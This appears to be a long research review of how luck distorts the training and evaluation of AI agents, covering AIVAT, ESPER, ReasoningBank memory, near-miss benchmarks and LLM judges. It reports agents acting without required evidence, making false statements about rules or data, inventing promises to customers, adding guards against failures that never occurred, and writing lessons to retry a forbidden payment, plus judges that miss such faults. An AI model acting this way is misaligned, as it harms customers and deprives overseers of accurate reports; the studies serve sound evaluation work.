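When a program played no-limit Texas hold'em against itself, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation of its results from about 26 chips a hand to about 8. The number of hands needed to detect a given difference in skill is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so it fell by a factor of about ten.

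Correcting for luck can change the conclusion about who played better. In 2019 the program Pluribus played 10,000 hands of poker at a table with five professionals and lost chips overall. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) gives its raw result as a loss of 70 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand, with a standard error of 88. With AIVAT, the result was a gain of 48 with a standard error of 25, which was good evidence that Pluribus was the better player.

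Kim and Sandholm also show how such a correction can mislead. AIVAT is fair only if someone sets the estimated values before seeing the hands they will apply to. When they chose values for the Pluribus hands to fit a conclusion, they could "prove", with overwhelming statistical significance, either that every player at the table had won or that every player had lost. They knew of nobody who had used AIVAT this way, and they did not dispute the original result.

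A reviewer who waits until after an incident to decide what counted as bad luck can excuse or condemn almost any decision an AI agent made. Writing down the estimated risks before the run would prevent this, although nobody knows the odds of a missing backup as precisely as the odds of drawing an ace.

### Imitating successful runs

Some training methods avoid credit assignment by collecting many runs and teaching the model to imitate the ones that went well. Language model developers often do this by generating several answers and training on the best. A related method, the Decision Transformer, learns from all the runs but labels each with its return. The user then specifies a high return, and the model predicts what the agent did in runs that achieved it.

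Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show why asking for a high return can go wrong. In their simplest example, one action always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time and loses 6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. A third is also a gamble but never pays exactly 1. The training data come from an agent that chose among the three at random. Among the runs that returned 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the gamble and won. A model asked for a return of 1 copies those proportions, and its average return is:

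(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) = −0.17

The safe action would have earned 1 every time. More data can't fix this, because the runs that lost 6 carry a different label, so the model learns as if the gamble always wins. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the general result as choosing actions whose best outcomes are good, rather than actions that are good on average.

Paster and colleagues prove that asking for a result works reliably only if the result doesn't depend on chance. Their method, ESPER, groups runs by how the agent behaved, while a second network checks that the groups contain no information about how chance turned out. ESPER then labels each run with its group's average return, so a winning gamble gets the label −2.5 instead of 1. On the gambling task, ESPER scored the maximum of 1, compared with −0.02 for the Decision Transformer. In a version of the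 number puzzle 2048, it succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 57%. ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its results can vary with how the runs happen to be grouped.

*Dichotomy of Control* (2022) similarly trains the model to aim only for what its actions can control. In environments with a lot of chance, this worked better than asking the model for a high return. The method still couldn't combine the good parts of different mediocre runs into a better one, which many other reinforcement learning methods can do.

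Imitating successful runs can work even when some of them succeeded by luck. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that if each run either succeeds or fails, and success is the real goal, perfectly imitating the successful runs never lowers the success rate. Lucky successes do no harm on average because an action that succeeds more often also supplies more of the runs to imitate. Russo also shows that REINFORCE with success-or-failure rewards is a special case that takes one small step towards imitating the successful runs before collecting new runs.

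However, imitating successful runs may improve the policy very little. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the agent starts by choosing equally, one round of imitation raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Similarly, in the backup example, if success means that nobody loses any files, skipping the check succeeds 99% of the time and checking always succeeds. An agent that starts by checking half the time would check 50.25% of the time after one round, because a success counts the same whether the agent was careful or lucky, and a loss of 5,000 units only removes one run from the set it imitates.

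A stricter definition of success can make the learned policy much worse. Suppose a developer keeps only the most efficient runs, those that finish 10 units ahead of a run with a check. All of these runs skipped the check, so an agent that imitated them would always skip it. Russo finds the same pattern in a simulation with one reliably good action and 99 mediocre ones whose results vary widely. Raising the standard for success improved the policy at first, because the good action met it more often than the others. Beyond a certain point, only the volatile actions could meet it, and performance fell.

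When a language model writes an answer to a mathematics problem, each word it chooses is added to the text, so outside luck doesn't affect the result. But if the model is working as an agent, its results also depend on networks, files and other people. A successful trajectory may then include what Russo calls "lucky draws" from the environment, which imitation can't reproduce.

### What these corrections depend on

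Luck adds noise to an ordinary policy gradient but doesn't bias it. The noise can make learning very slow, but with enough runs the updates average out in the right direction. More runs don't remove the error if the training method selects for luck, as when a developer keeps only the fastest deletions, or if a baseline contains information about the action.

A correction also can't reveal a harm that is absent from the data. If a batch of runs includes no loss, an ordinary baseline learned from it would give each skipped check a credit of +5. A model of nature's moves fitted to the same runs would contain no bad luck to correct for, so the +5 would still count as skill. A simulator in which every folder had a backup would give the same result, however many alternative runs it generated. Feedback on individual steps could penalize the skipped check even when no loss has occurred, but whoever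 gives it has to know that the check matters.

Better information about the environment can help before anyone is harmed. If an audit shows how often backups are missing, a developer can build that rate into the simulator, along with an estimate of how often users need their files. The agent can then encounter simulated losses many times in training without destroying anyone's work, and its policy will be about as good as those two estimates.

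## Agents that write lessons from their own runs

An agent that learns from its own written lessons needs no retraining. Reflexion, from 2023, was an early example. According to *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Reflexion agent whose solution was wrong prompts itself to explain the error and stores the explanation. This works well when there was an error to explain, as in a failed attempt at a maths problem. But a sound plan can also fail, and an agent that has to explain the error may then find one that isn't there.

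Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, extended the idea to successful runs. Their system works in four steps:

1. After a run, the model reads the trajectory and judges whether the run succeeded.
2. If it succeeded, an instruction asks the model why, and what strategies are worth keeping. If it failed, a different instruction asks why it failed and how to prevent that.
3. The model writes up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and some advice. The system adds them all to its memory and never prunes them.
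4. Before a new task, the system finds the most similar past task and adds its lessons to the agent's instructions.

Lessons from its own runs raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% on 684 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. On the 187 shopping tasks, the success rate was 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from failures added, a difference of only six tasks.

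In the first step, the model judged 72.7% of runs on the shopping tasks correctly, so it used the wrong instruction for more than a quarter of them. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of varying accuracy and found that results differed little when accuracy was between 70% and 90%. Even a perfect judge wouldn't remove luck, because a sound decision can still lead to failure.

### A lesson from one chance failure

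In one experiment from a larger study by Nakayashiki, 11 language models almost always kept using the more reliable tool after it failed once. The study's main question was what happens when the models also read a lesson based on that failure.

Nakayashiki invented 256 small workplaces, or "worlds", each with a recurring task such as sending invoices or rebuilding a search index. Two tools could do the task at the same cost, and a log recorded the results of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%, with a gap of at least 15 percentage points. If the better tool had failed once more and the worse one had succeeded once more, the better tool would still have been clearly ahead.

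For each world, Nakayashiki scripted four versions of the previous run. The agent chose either the better tool or the worse one, and the run either succeeded or ended in a temporary error, such as a server being briefly unavailable. A model then wrote a lesson from each version, using ReasoningBank's instructions with small changes.

Next, a fresh session of the same model, called the reader, received the log, the result of the previous run and one note from memory, then named the tool it would use first. The note was either the lesson from that run, the lesson from the same choice with the opposite outcome, an irrelevant fact, or a bare instruction to use the worse tool. The 11 models produced 90,084 valid answers. Nakayashiki published the design and planned analysis before collecting any answers.

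The table shows how often readers chose the worse tool when the previous run had used the better one.

| Result of the previous run | Lesson from that run | Lesson from the opposite outcome | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance failure | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Success | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

All the readers in the top row had the same log and knew about the same failure. Only the note differed, so the lesson written from the failure must account for the rise from 0.4% to 11.6%. A lesson might also change choices regardless of the outcome, so Nakayashiki subtracted the difference that the lesson made after a success, which was about zero. That left an effect of 11.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9.7 to 12.6.

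The failure lesson had almost no effect when the reader had just heard about a success (0.2%). Readers needed both the lesson and the news of a failure to switch.

The lesson added no evidence about the tools, since its writer had seen only the log and the run, and the reader knew about both. A reader who understood this should have given the lesson no weight. But the readers knew only that the notes came from earlier runs, so they may have assumed that the advice was based on more experience than a single failure.

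In half of the worlds, the log also included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The effect was 4.2 points in those worlds and 18.1 points in the others. Switching is clearly a mistake when the log includes this statement. Without it, a reader could suspect that the failure was a sign of changed conditions, so some of the 11.2-point average may reflect a defensible choice. That defence is fairly weak, though, because according to every log the tools' record had been stable for months, both tools were operational according to the task description, and readers with an irrelevant note hardly ever switched.

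### After a lucky success

Nakayashiki found no comparable effect when the worse tool had succeeded by luck. In that case, readers chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. The estimated effect was 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro may be an exception, since it chose the worse tool in eight of 256 worlds with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant note.

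This is reassuring only for agents that have a good log. Here, the log contained hundreds of runs that were evidence against any lesson praising the worse tool. An agent that skips a backup check, loses nothing and writes that old folders are safe to delete usually has no such record to contradict it. The scripts may also have affected the result, because the agent in the good decision said it chose its tool for being more reliable, while the agent in the bad decision gave no reason, which left the writer less of a strategy to praise.

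### What the lessons contained

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never switched to the worse tool after a chance failure, while Qwen 3.8 Max switched 39.1% of the time.

In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 called the failure "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised keeping the tool. Qwen's lesson from a failed backup was to try the other backup tool in the same run before giving up. This is reasonable advice for the middle of a run, but the next reader took it as a reason to start with the other tool, which had worked in 196 of its last 365 runs, compared with 309 for the one that had just failed. The log in that world also included a note that failures were independent.

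Grok 4.7 wrote a more general lesson, calling a tool's historical success rate "a weak tie-break, not a health check". The reader of that lesson then chose a tool with a 66% success rate over one with 86%. Nakayashiki picked these two examples from cases where the reader had switched, so they don't show how common such lessons are.

Neither searching lessons for the worse tool's name nor testing models with planted instructions would have identified the models at risk of switching to that tool. Claude Opus 5.5 named it in 67% of its failure lessons and never switched, while Grok named it in none and switched 10.5% of the time. Kimi K3 ignored the bare order to use the worse tool in all 1,024 of its answers, but it followed its own failure lessons and used that tool in 12.5% of worlds.

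Nakayashiki suggests several explanations without testing them. The fault could lie with ReasoningBank's failure instruction, under which the model must explain why the run failed and give "concrete, actionable recovery procedures". This assumes that something needs fixing. The fault could also lie with the model reading the lesson, which may apply advice about recovering from an error to a run that has had no error yet. Each model wrote and read its own lessons, so the data can't separate these two explanations. It's also possible that the advice hardly mattered and the models reacted to reading about the failure twice. A note that recorded the failure as a plain fact, with no advice, would test this.

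### Two rewritten instructions

Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the writing instructions. The first added a three-sentence note that told the writer to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, warned that a single outcome is not by itself evidence either way, and said to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. The second replaced the separate instructions for success and failure with one neutral instruction, and told the writer to say so if nothing about the task needed to change.

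The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one.

| Model | Irrelevant note | Standard lesson | With the note on decision quality | With one neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
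| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| Average of all 11 | 0.4% | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

Both changes helped on average, but neither clearly helped Mistral Large 4. The neutral instruction did better overall. It combined neutral wording with permission to change nothing, so it isn't clear which of the two helped.

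A more serious worry is that these changes could also stop an agent from learning about real faults. Every failure in the study was a temporary error, so a lesson writer that always answered "change nothing" would have done as well as possible. It would give the same answer after an update broke the tool. A fair test would mix chance failures with real breakdowns and count both unnecessary lessons and missed ones.

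Another problem with the note on decision quality is that it bases advice about the next action on whether the last one was sound. The agent that trusted a backup log and lost a year of someone's work had made a sound decision. It should still check the backup next time if it had little earlier evidence about such logs, but an agent that followed the note literally would recommend no change.

Nakayashiki studied one lesson, read once, and the reader only named a tool without running it. Real agents collect many lessons, which could make the problem better or worse. Later successes could outweigh one bad lesson, but a lesson that steers an agent away from the better tool also prevents the runs that would correct it, as in the hot stove effect. The study also can't show how often real agents face such a choice.

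### Guards against failures that never happened

Some systems let a model revise its whole harness, meaning the prompts, tools and rules around it. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model asked to do this would fix a problem that didn't exist. Five models read records of a simple board game and could switch on any of four guards. One guard blocked "special-rule violations", which never occurred in the recorded games, and the records labelled every move as legal.

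The models switched on that guard in none of the 60 runs where the moves showed no pattern, but in 15 of the 60 where a few games happened to visit the same square twice. In those 15, they cited legal moves as probable violations. One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15, and two models never switched it on, so the 25% rate is weak evidence of how models behave in general.

The experiment is more informative about what causes the mistake. It needed three conditions at once:

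- **A pattern that resembles a familiar rule.** Repetition matters in chess. Three patterns with no such association produced no false guards in 180 runs.
- **Doubt about the rules.** One added sentence stating that the list of rules was complete cut the number from 15 to zero.
- **An instruction that assumes failure.** The original told the models that they were looking at failing games and should remove the failures. Asking instead for whatever guards the records warranted also cut the number to zero.

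The last result fits Nakayashiki's suggestion that ReasoningBank's failure instruction prompts the writer to find a fault. The support is indirect, since the task was different and most of the effect came from one model.

Wang and colleagues then let the models revise the harness over four rounds, with a neutral instruction. When the system accepted any guard that didn't lower the score and never removed one, the useless guard got into 11 of 60 harnesses. It blocked nothing, so it didn't lower the score. When the system accepted only changes that improved the score, the useless guard got into two of 60, both times because the model had proposed it together with useful ones. A third rule required the model to cite a real failure that the guard would have prevented. This kept the useless guard out every time, and the models still adopted both useful guards in all 60 cases.

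So a stricter standard of evidence doesn't have to block real fixes. But these failures were easy to find because the records labelled illegal moves. An agent that found ten missing backups before anyone lost a file would have no failure to cite, so a system with this rule would reject its proposal to start checking for backups, unless the rule also accepted near misses as evidence.

### Revisions that passed by luck

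A revision can also survive because of a lucky test. Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scale and Selection*, used one coding agent to control a simulated robot arm and another to revise its harness after each batch of runs. With five runs in a batch, one chance result changes the success rate by 20 percentage points.

When the system kept every revision, performance got worse. With batches of five, success on the training tasks fell from 40% to zero within 20 rounds. With batches of 100, it rose from 42% to 47% and then fell to 34% by the eighth round. Bad revisions stayed in place, and later revisions built on them. ReasoningBank also adds every lesson to its memory without testing whether it helps.

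Wei and colleagues then kept a revision only if it beat the current harness on the same set of tasks. After 30 rounds with batches of 100 runs, success on new tasks was 67%, compared with 51% for the original harness. Revisions based on small batches still generalized poorly. With batches of ten, the training score rose from 30% to 70%, but success on new tasks was only 54%, and with batches of five it was 47%. Each batch size had only one trial, so the smaller differences could be luck. The gain with batches of 100 is more convincing because the other harnesses tested from that trial also did at least as well as the original.

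Batches of 100 would still be too small to detect rare harms reliably. Suppose a revision drops the backup check, which saves enough time to finish two more tasks in every 100, but each run now has a 1% chance of destroying someone's work. If the test counts this as one failed task, the revision scores higher unless it happens at least twice in a batch, so the revision would pass about 74% of the time. Weighting the loss by its true severity would help only in batches where a loss occurred.

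### A shortcut that spread

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran ReasoningBank and a similar system repeatedly on the same tasks. They gave the lesson writer the benchmark's evaluation of each run, which removed most of the noise that comes from a model grading its own runs. Even so, with GPT-5-mini, adding memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On one group of coding-site tasks, the gap between the best and worst of three runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. The increase was less consistent with two other models.

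Six ReasoningBank runs on the shopping tasks differed by as much as eight points, or 15 tasks. Ouyang and colleagues gained six tasks from failure lessons, so their result looks like weak evidence that those lessons help, although they used a different model.

The order of tasks also mattered. The benchmark begins with easier tasks, and in that order ReasoningBank raised average success from 54.8% to 56.3%, a gain small enough to be chance. In two shuffled orders, success fell to about 50%, below what the agent achieved with no memory. Success partly recovered when the lesson writer received more detail about the scoring, the website's error messages and what the agent could do.

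One group of lessons shows how a lucky success can affect later runs. Some tasks required travel distances from a map website that didn't always load. The agent sometimes gave up on the site and estimated the distance with the haversine formula, which gives the length of the shortest path over the Earth's surface and ignores roads. The answer was occasionally right, so the agent saved the method as a lesson. The earlier it saved the lesson, the more often it used the method later.

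This seems to contradict Nakayashiki's result for lucky successes, but the agent here had no log showing how often the estimate was wrong. Ye and colleagues traced the lesson through the agent's memory but ran no controlled comparison, so part of the spread may have another cause. For example, if the website kept failing, the agent would have needed a fallback anyway.

### Checking lessons before storing them

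*MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists accidental successes among the things that corrupt an agent's memory. In the system it describes, a model scores each run on whether it completed the task, whether the evidence supports it, whether its actions were valid and whether the lesson would apply elsewhere. A lesson becomes active only if the run scores at least 0.70 out of 1 and the system's confidence is at least 0.60. The system discards other lessons, holds them back or keeps them as warnings. The score stays attached to the lesson, so the system can later give a doubtful lesson less weight or archive it.

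MemGuard beat ReasoningBank in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 7.9 points. It also beat a version that used the scores only once, to decide what to store. These gains in task success don't show how well the system filters out luck. None of the four criteria measures whether the decision was sound when the agent made it. A deletion made without checking for a backup could score well on the first three if nobody missed the files. If the better tool failed by chance, the failure could enter memory as a warning against that tool.

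*Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) addresses a different weakness, that an agent may defend its own mistakes. In its example, the rules forbid paying for a reservation change with a travel certificate. The agent tries it, the payment fails, and the agent blames the order of its steps. It then writes a lesson that recommends trying the forbidden payment again in a different order. The paper proposes having different agents carry out the task, a third party write the lesson, and reviewers approve it unanimously before the system stores it.

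Outside reviewers could catch that mistake, because they can read the rule against certificates. Requiring them all to approve a lesson makes the check strict. If each of three reviewers independently approved 30% of bad lessons and 90% of good ones, only 2.7% of the bad lessons and 73% of the good ones would pass. Luck is harder to filter out this way, because reviewers who all read about the same lucky run are not independent. Having several agents attempt the task helps more with common failures, since each attempt is a new sample, but three attempts at a deletion with a 1% risk would all end well 97% of the time.

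## Testing whether an action was justified when taken

Reading one trajectory can expose a careless deletion that three repeated runs would seldom reveal, because the trajectory shows whether the agent looked for a backup first. Several tests published in 2026 build on this by scoring both the evidence an agent gathered before acting and the state in which it left the files or database. The evidence score depends on what the agent did before acting, so luck affects it much less than it affects the outcome.

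### A lucky cancellation

Suppose an airline gives refunds for flights cancelled within 24 hours of booking, or later if the customer bought insurance. A customer without insurance asks an AI agent to cancel a flight and says they booked it that morning. The agent could look up the booking date with a single tool call, but it takes the customer's word and cancels. The customer was telling the truth, so the airline's database ends up the same as if the agent had checked.

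This run would pass most tests of customer-service agents, because those tests compare the final database with the correct one. If the customer had booked a week earlier, the agent would have issued an undue refund by acting the same way. The run is therefore a near miss, like those that aviation and nuclear regulators collect reports of.

The example comes from Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, who developed a way to count such runs:

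1. A language model turns each written rule into a short program that decides whether a change is allowed. The program for cancellations looks up the booking date.
2. After the agent's run, the software finds every action that changed data and runs the matching program.
3. When the program needs a fact, the software searches the agent's earlier tool calls for it. Any tool that supplies the fact will do, but the customer's own statement doesn't count.
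4. If the agent never obtained the fact and the final database is still correct, the run is a near miss.

Agents are easily led to do this. In another example from the same source, a patient booking a clinic appointment mentions being a Gold member, which affects the price. Nearly every agent calculated the payment without looking up the membership.

Other benchmarks apply the same idea to different kinds of work. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) marks the goal, the process and the evidence separately, so code that passes every hidden test gets no mark for evidence if the agent never tested the version it submitted. *CXBench* (2026) judges separately whether the agent filed a bank dispute correctly and whether it made the required disclosures first. *BizAgentBench* (2026) accepts any permitted route to the goal but fails an agent that lets an account drop below its required reserve, even if later transactions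 restore the balance.

The evidence must also concern the thing the agent acts on. Suppose a customer asks for a refund of charge C2, a duplicate. The agent looks up charge C1, sees $49.99, and refunds that amount on C2. By coincidence, C2 was also $49.99 and qualified for a refund, so the refund was correct. SafeActBench, the benchmark in *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026), would still fail this run because the agent established nothing about C2. The benchmark records where each fact came from and which charge, person or file it describes. A program then replays the run and checks that the agent had every required fact before it acted.

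### How often agents act without the evidence

Rabinovich and colleagues had six models attempt 50 airline tasks four times each. The tasks came from a corrected version of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under written company rules. Near misses made up 4% to 8.5% of each model's 200 runs. But in many runs the agent never changed any data, so it had no such check to skip. Among runs that did change data, the rate ranged from 8% for Qwen2.5-72B to 17% for GPT-5-chat (17 of 98 runs). Some of these runs failed, so near misses made up a larger share of the successful ones.

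The result depends heavily on the software that searches the trajectory. Software written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched the findings of a researcher who had read about 400 runs by hand. When GPT-5.1-Codex wrote the software, most of the alarms were false, and one agent's measured near-miss rate rose from 7% to 17% of all runs. Rabinovich and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4's version for their main results. The check that agents skipped most often was whether a new flight was still available. The researchers had added the tool for that check to the benchmark themselves, though they also accepted other ways of finding out.

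Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured a broader problem they call corrupt success, in which a run reaches the correct final state but breaks proper procedure. They used the airline and online shop tasks of the original τ-bench, and GPT-5 judged every run on six points. The agent had to follow the rules, describe them correctly, do what it claimed to have done, report data accurately, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions. A successful run that failed any of these counted as corrupt.

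| Model | Shop tasks passed | Passed without a violation | Airline tasks passed | Passed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

About 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt, as were 78% of Mistral's on the airline tasks. On the shop tasks, Mistral did better than Kimi by the usual score but worse when corrupt successes were excluded.

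Many of these violations did not involve skipped checks. On the airline tasks, false statements about the rules or the data made up 35% to 65% of each model's violations, and actions that broke a rule made up 24% to 35%. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that GPT-5 had flagged and confirmed about 94% of them. Because they read only the flagged runs, they couldn't tell how many violations GPT-5 had missed, including its own. They also found a few runs that passed by accident for a different reason. The simulated customer had confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never carried it out.

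SafeActBench has 656 cases, from refunds to healthcare and smart homes. In 86 of them, the model only has to say whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action. In the other 570, it must use tools to investigate, and then either act or correctly refrain from acting. Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in two harnesses. Eight of the ten combinations scored above 90% on the 86 judgement-only cases. The best combination overall, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, scored 97.7% on those cases but fully passed only 62.6% of the cases that required tools, and 67.2% of all cases.

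To test whether the cases with tools were simply harder, Lin and colleagues gave three combinations the same single-action cases in both forms. The combinations scored at least 95% on paper and at most 52% with tools. Evidently, an agent that can tell whether an action is justified may still fail to gather the evidence needed to justify it. Across all ten combinations, agents that attempted an action in a single-action case did so before they had all the required evidence 37% to 67% of the time. Once the evidence was complete, nine of the ten combinations acted correctly at least 93% of the time.

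The rates from these three studies answer different questions:

| Study | What counts as a fault | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabinovich and colleagues | The agent changed data without a fact that a rule required, but the final state was correct | Runs that changed data | 8–17% |
| Cao and colleagues | The final state was correct, but the agent failed at least one of six points | Runs with a correct final state | 27–78% |
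| Lin and colleagues | Missing evidence, a wrong action, unfinished work or stopping too early | All cases | 33–62% |

An agent that makes every check and then misquotes a fee produces a corrupt success but not a near miss. SafeActBench's failures include runs that achieved nothing, so they don't measure lucky success. The models and tasks also differed, so the figures can't show whether agents improved or got worse between March and October.

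Rates like these also tend to rise with the number of requirements. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) reports that of 164 runs that passed all seven checks on the final state, 151 (92%) failed at least one check on the trajectory. However, how serious each failure was depends on the business. Cao and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their score treats every violation as equally disqualifying.

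### What a judge can see

Writing a program to check every rule takes a lot of work, so developers often ask a language model to judge the agent's run instead. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested whether such judges notice when an agent skips a check. The agent's conduct varied while the ending often stayed the same, which is the reverse of the experiments on outcome bias.

Mohammadi built a simulated support desk with a scripted agent that always followed the procedure. The agent verified the customer, looked up the order, read the refund rules, checked eligibility, paid the refund or referred the case to a person, and then replied. A program made one change to a correct run, such as removing the eligibility check, so every faulty run had a matching correct run. Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply to the customer unchanged.

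One judge, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, was given only the customer's request and the final reply, which contained no trace of the fault. It flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with those four kinds of fault, but it flagged their clean twins just as often. How often it flagged a run depended on the kind of case. It flagged 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in a full-price refund, and none of 50 clean runs in three kinds of case where no refund was due.

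Mohammadi's remedy is paired discrimination, the share of faulty runs a judge flags minus the share of their clean twins it flags. A judge scores 0 if it flags 76% of each group, and 1 if it flags every faulty run and none of the twins.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, request and reply only | 61% | 33% | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, told to check each step | 86% | 0% | 0.83 |
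| Llama 3.1 8B, told to check each step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

The last column isn't exactly the difference between the other two because some clean runs had several faulty twins and some twins weren't judged. The Llama judge had the highest detection rate but was useless because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs.

When the Qwen judge saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. Mohammadi later separated the effect of seeing the steps from the effect of the instruction. A judge that saw every step but was asked only to assess the reply scored 0.69 on those faults, compared with 1.00 for one told to check each step. The judge without that instruction still caught every refund made without the eligibility check. Most of the errors it missed were less consequential, such as fetching the order twice instead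 of reading the refund rules.

Checking the steps didn't lead the judge to check the reply. Some replies contained an invented promise or claim, such as having cancelled a subscription that didn't exist. The step-checking judge caught one of the four invented sentences in all eight runs where it appeared, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs.

The perfect score on skipped checks also comes from artificial faults, each a single departure from a written procedure. When Qwen itself ran the support desk 60 times, a rule-checking program found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped too early. The step-checking judge caught six of them and also flagged four of the other 47 runs. Even on scripted runs, where the judge raised no false alarms in 100, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if only 5% of real runs were faulty, nearly half of the judge's flags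 could be false.

Judges may find other kinds of harm harder to detect. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared judges with experts' labels on 292 runs by web agents. Language-model judges had F1 scores of 84% to 90% for needless repetition but only 27% to 34% for unintended side effects. F1 combines the share of real cases a judge finds with the share of its flags that are right. Only 19 runs had side effects, so the scores for them are imprecise. One possible reason for the gap is that a changed setting may not appear on the final page, while a repeated click is easy to see in the list of steps.

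Even a judge that finds the right evidence may not rely on it. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge inspected a database and found strong evidence that an agent had moved the data correctly, but deferred to a supposed expert's claim that the job had failed. A judge that hears that a deletion ended in a loss might similarly set aside good evidence about the decision to delete, though the example concerned whether the task had succeeded, not whether the agent had acted sensibly.

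### Harmless because it couldn't act

A harmless result can also come from incompetence. Suppose a user asks a phone agent to download a song, and a page appears that requires a paid subscription. The agent could ask the user before paying, which is safe, or tap the button to subscribe, which is unsafe. It could also tap an empty part of the screen because it can't find the controls, which avoids the charge but doesn't show any judgement.

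In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 700 such moments from real phone interactions in more than 130 apps. They asked eight agents for their next action and scored 684 of the cases automatically.

| Phone agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing useful | Safe share of the relevant actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
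| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 31.4% |

AutoGLM was harmless 90.5% of the time, almost as often as Claude, but it took the safe action in only 19% of cases. If its developers improved only its ability to find buttons, it could easily become more dangerous.

Tang and colleagues came close to showing the reverse by making agents less capable. On 200 cases, they removed the screenshots that several models relied on. The average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, while the rate of doing nothing useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. On a test that counted only harm, the agents would have scored as safer without the screenshots.

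The "nothing useful" category includes any action that matched neither the safe nor the unsafe answer on file, so some of those actions may have been sensible alternatives. Tang and colleagues found that the agent had asked the user for guidance in 98 of the category's 2,390 cases. Counting all 98 as safe raised no agent's safe rate by more than 4.8 points.

### Whether models look before they act

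In the airline and refund tests, an agent has to realise that it needs a fact. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, instead gave models an explicit choice between inspecting safety evidence first and launching without it. The models played professionals deciding whether to launch a system, such as an emergency triage assistant. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. Tafveez varied the penalty for inspecting, the chance that inspection would reveal a problem, and the severity of the problem.

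When the prompt offered a named report, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%. Severity had a large effect, with o3's rate rising from 15% for negligible problems to 89% for severe ones. Raising the probability of a problem from 10% to 70% had much less effect, increasing inspection by at most 21 percentage points for any model.

We can estimate from the payoffs when inspecting is worthwhile. Suppose any problem would make the launch fail, and inspecting would always reveal it in time to cancel. If *p* is the chance of a problem, inspecting avoids an expected loss of 150*p* points, which is 15 points at a 10% chance, 60 at 40% and 105 at 70%. Inspection cost 0, 10, 30 or 60 points, except in one condition with no fixed price. At a 10% chance, a model should therefore skip the inspection if it costs 30 or 60 points, while at 70%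 it should inspect at any of these prices.

By this standard, the models responded too weakly to probability, and they were sometimes right to skip the inspection. Opus 4.8 may have inspected too often. It inspected 85% of the time even when past problems had been documentation errors that needed no fix before launch, so it must often have paid for a report that was unlikely to change its decision. The test has no single right answer, though, because the prompt didn't state how likely each kind of problem was to make a launch fail.

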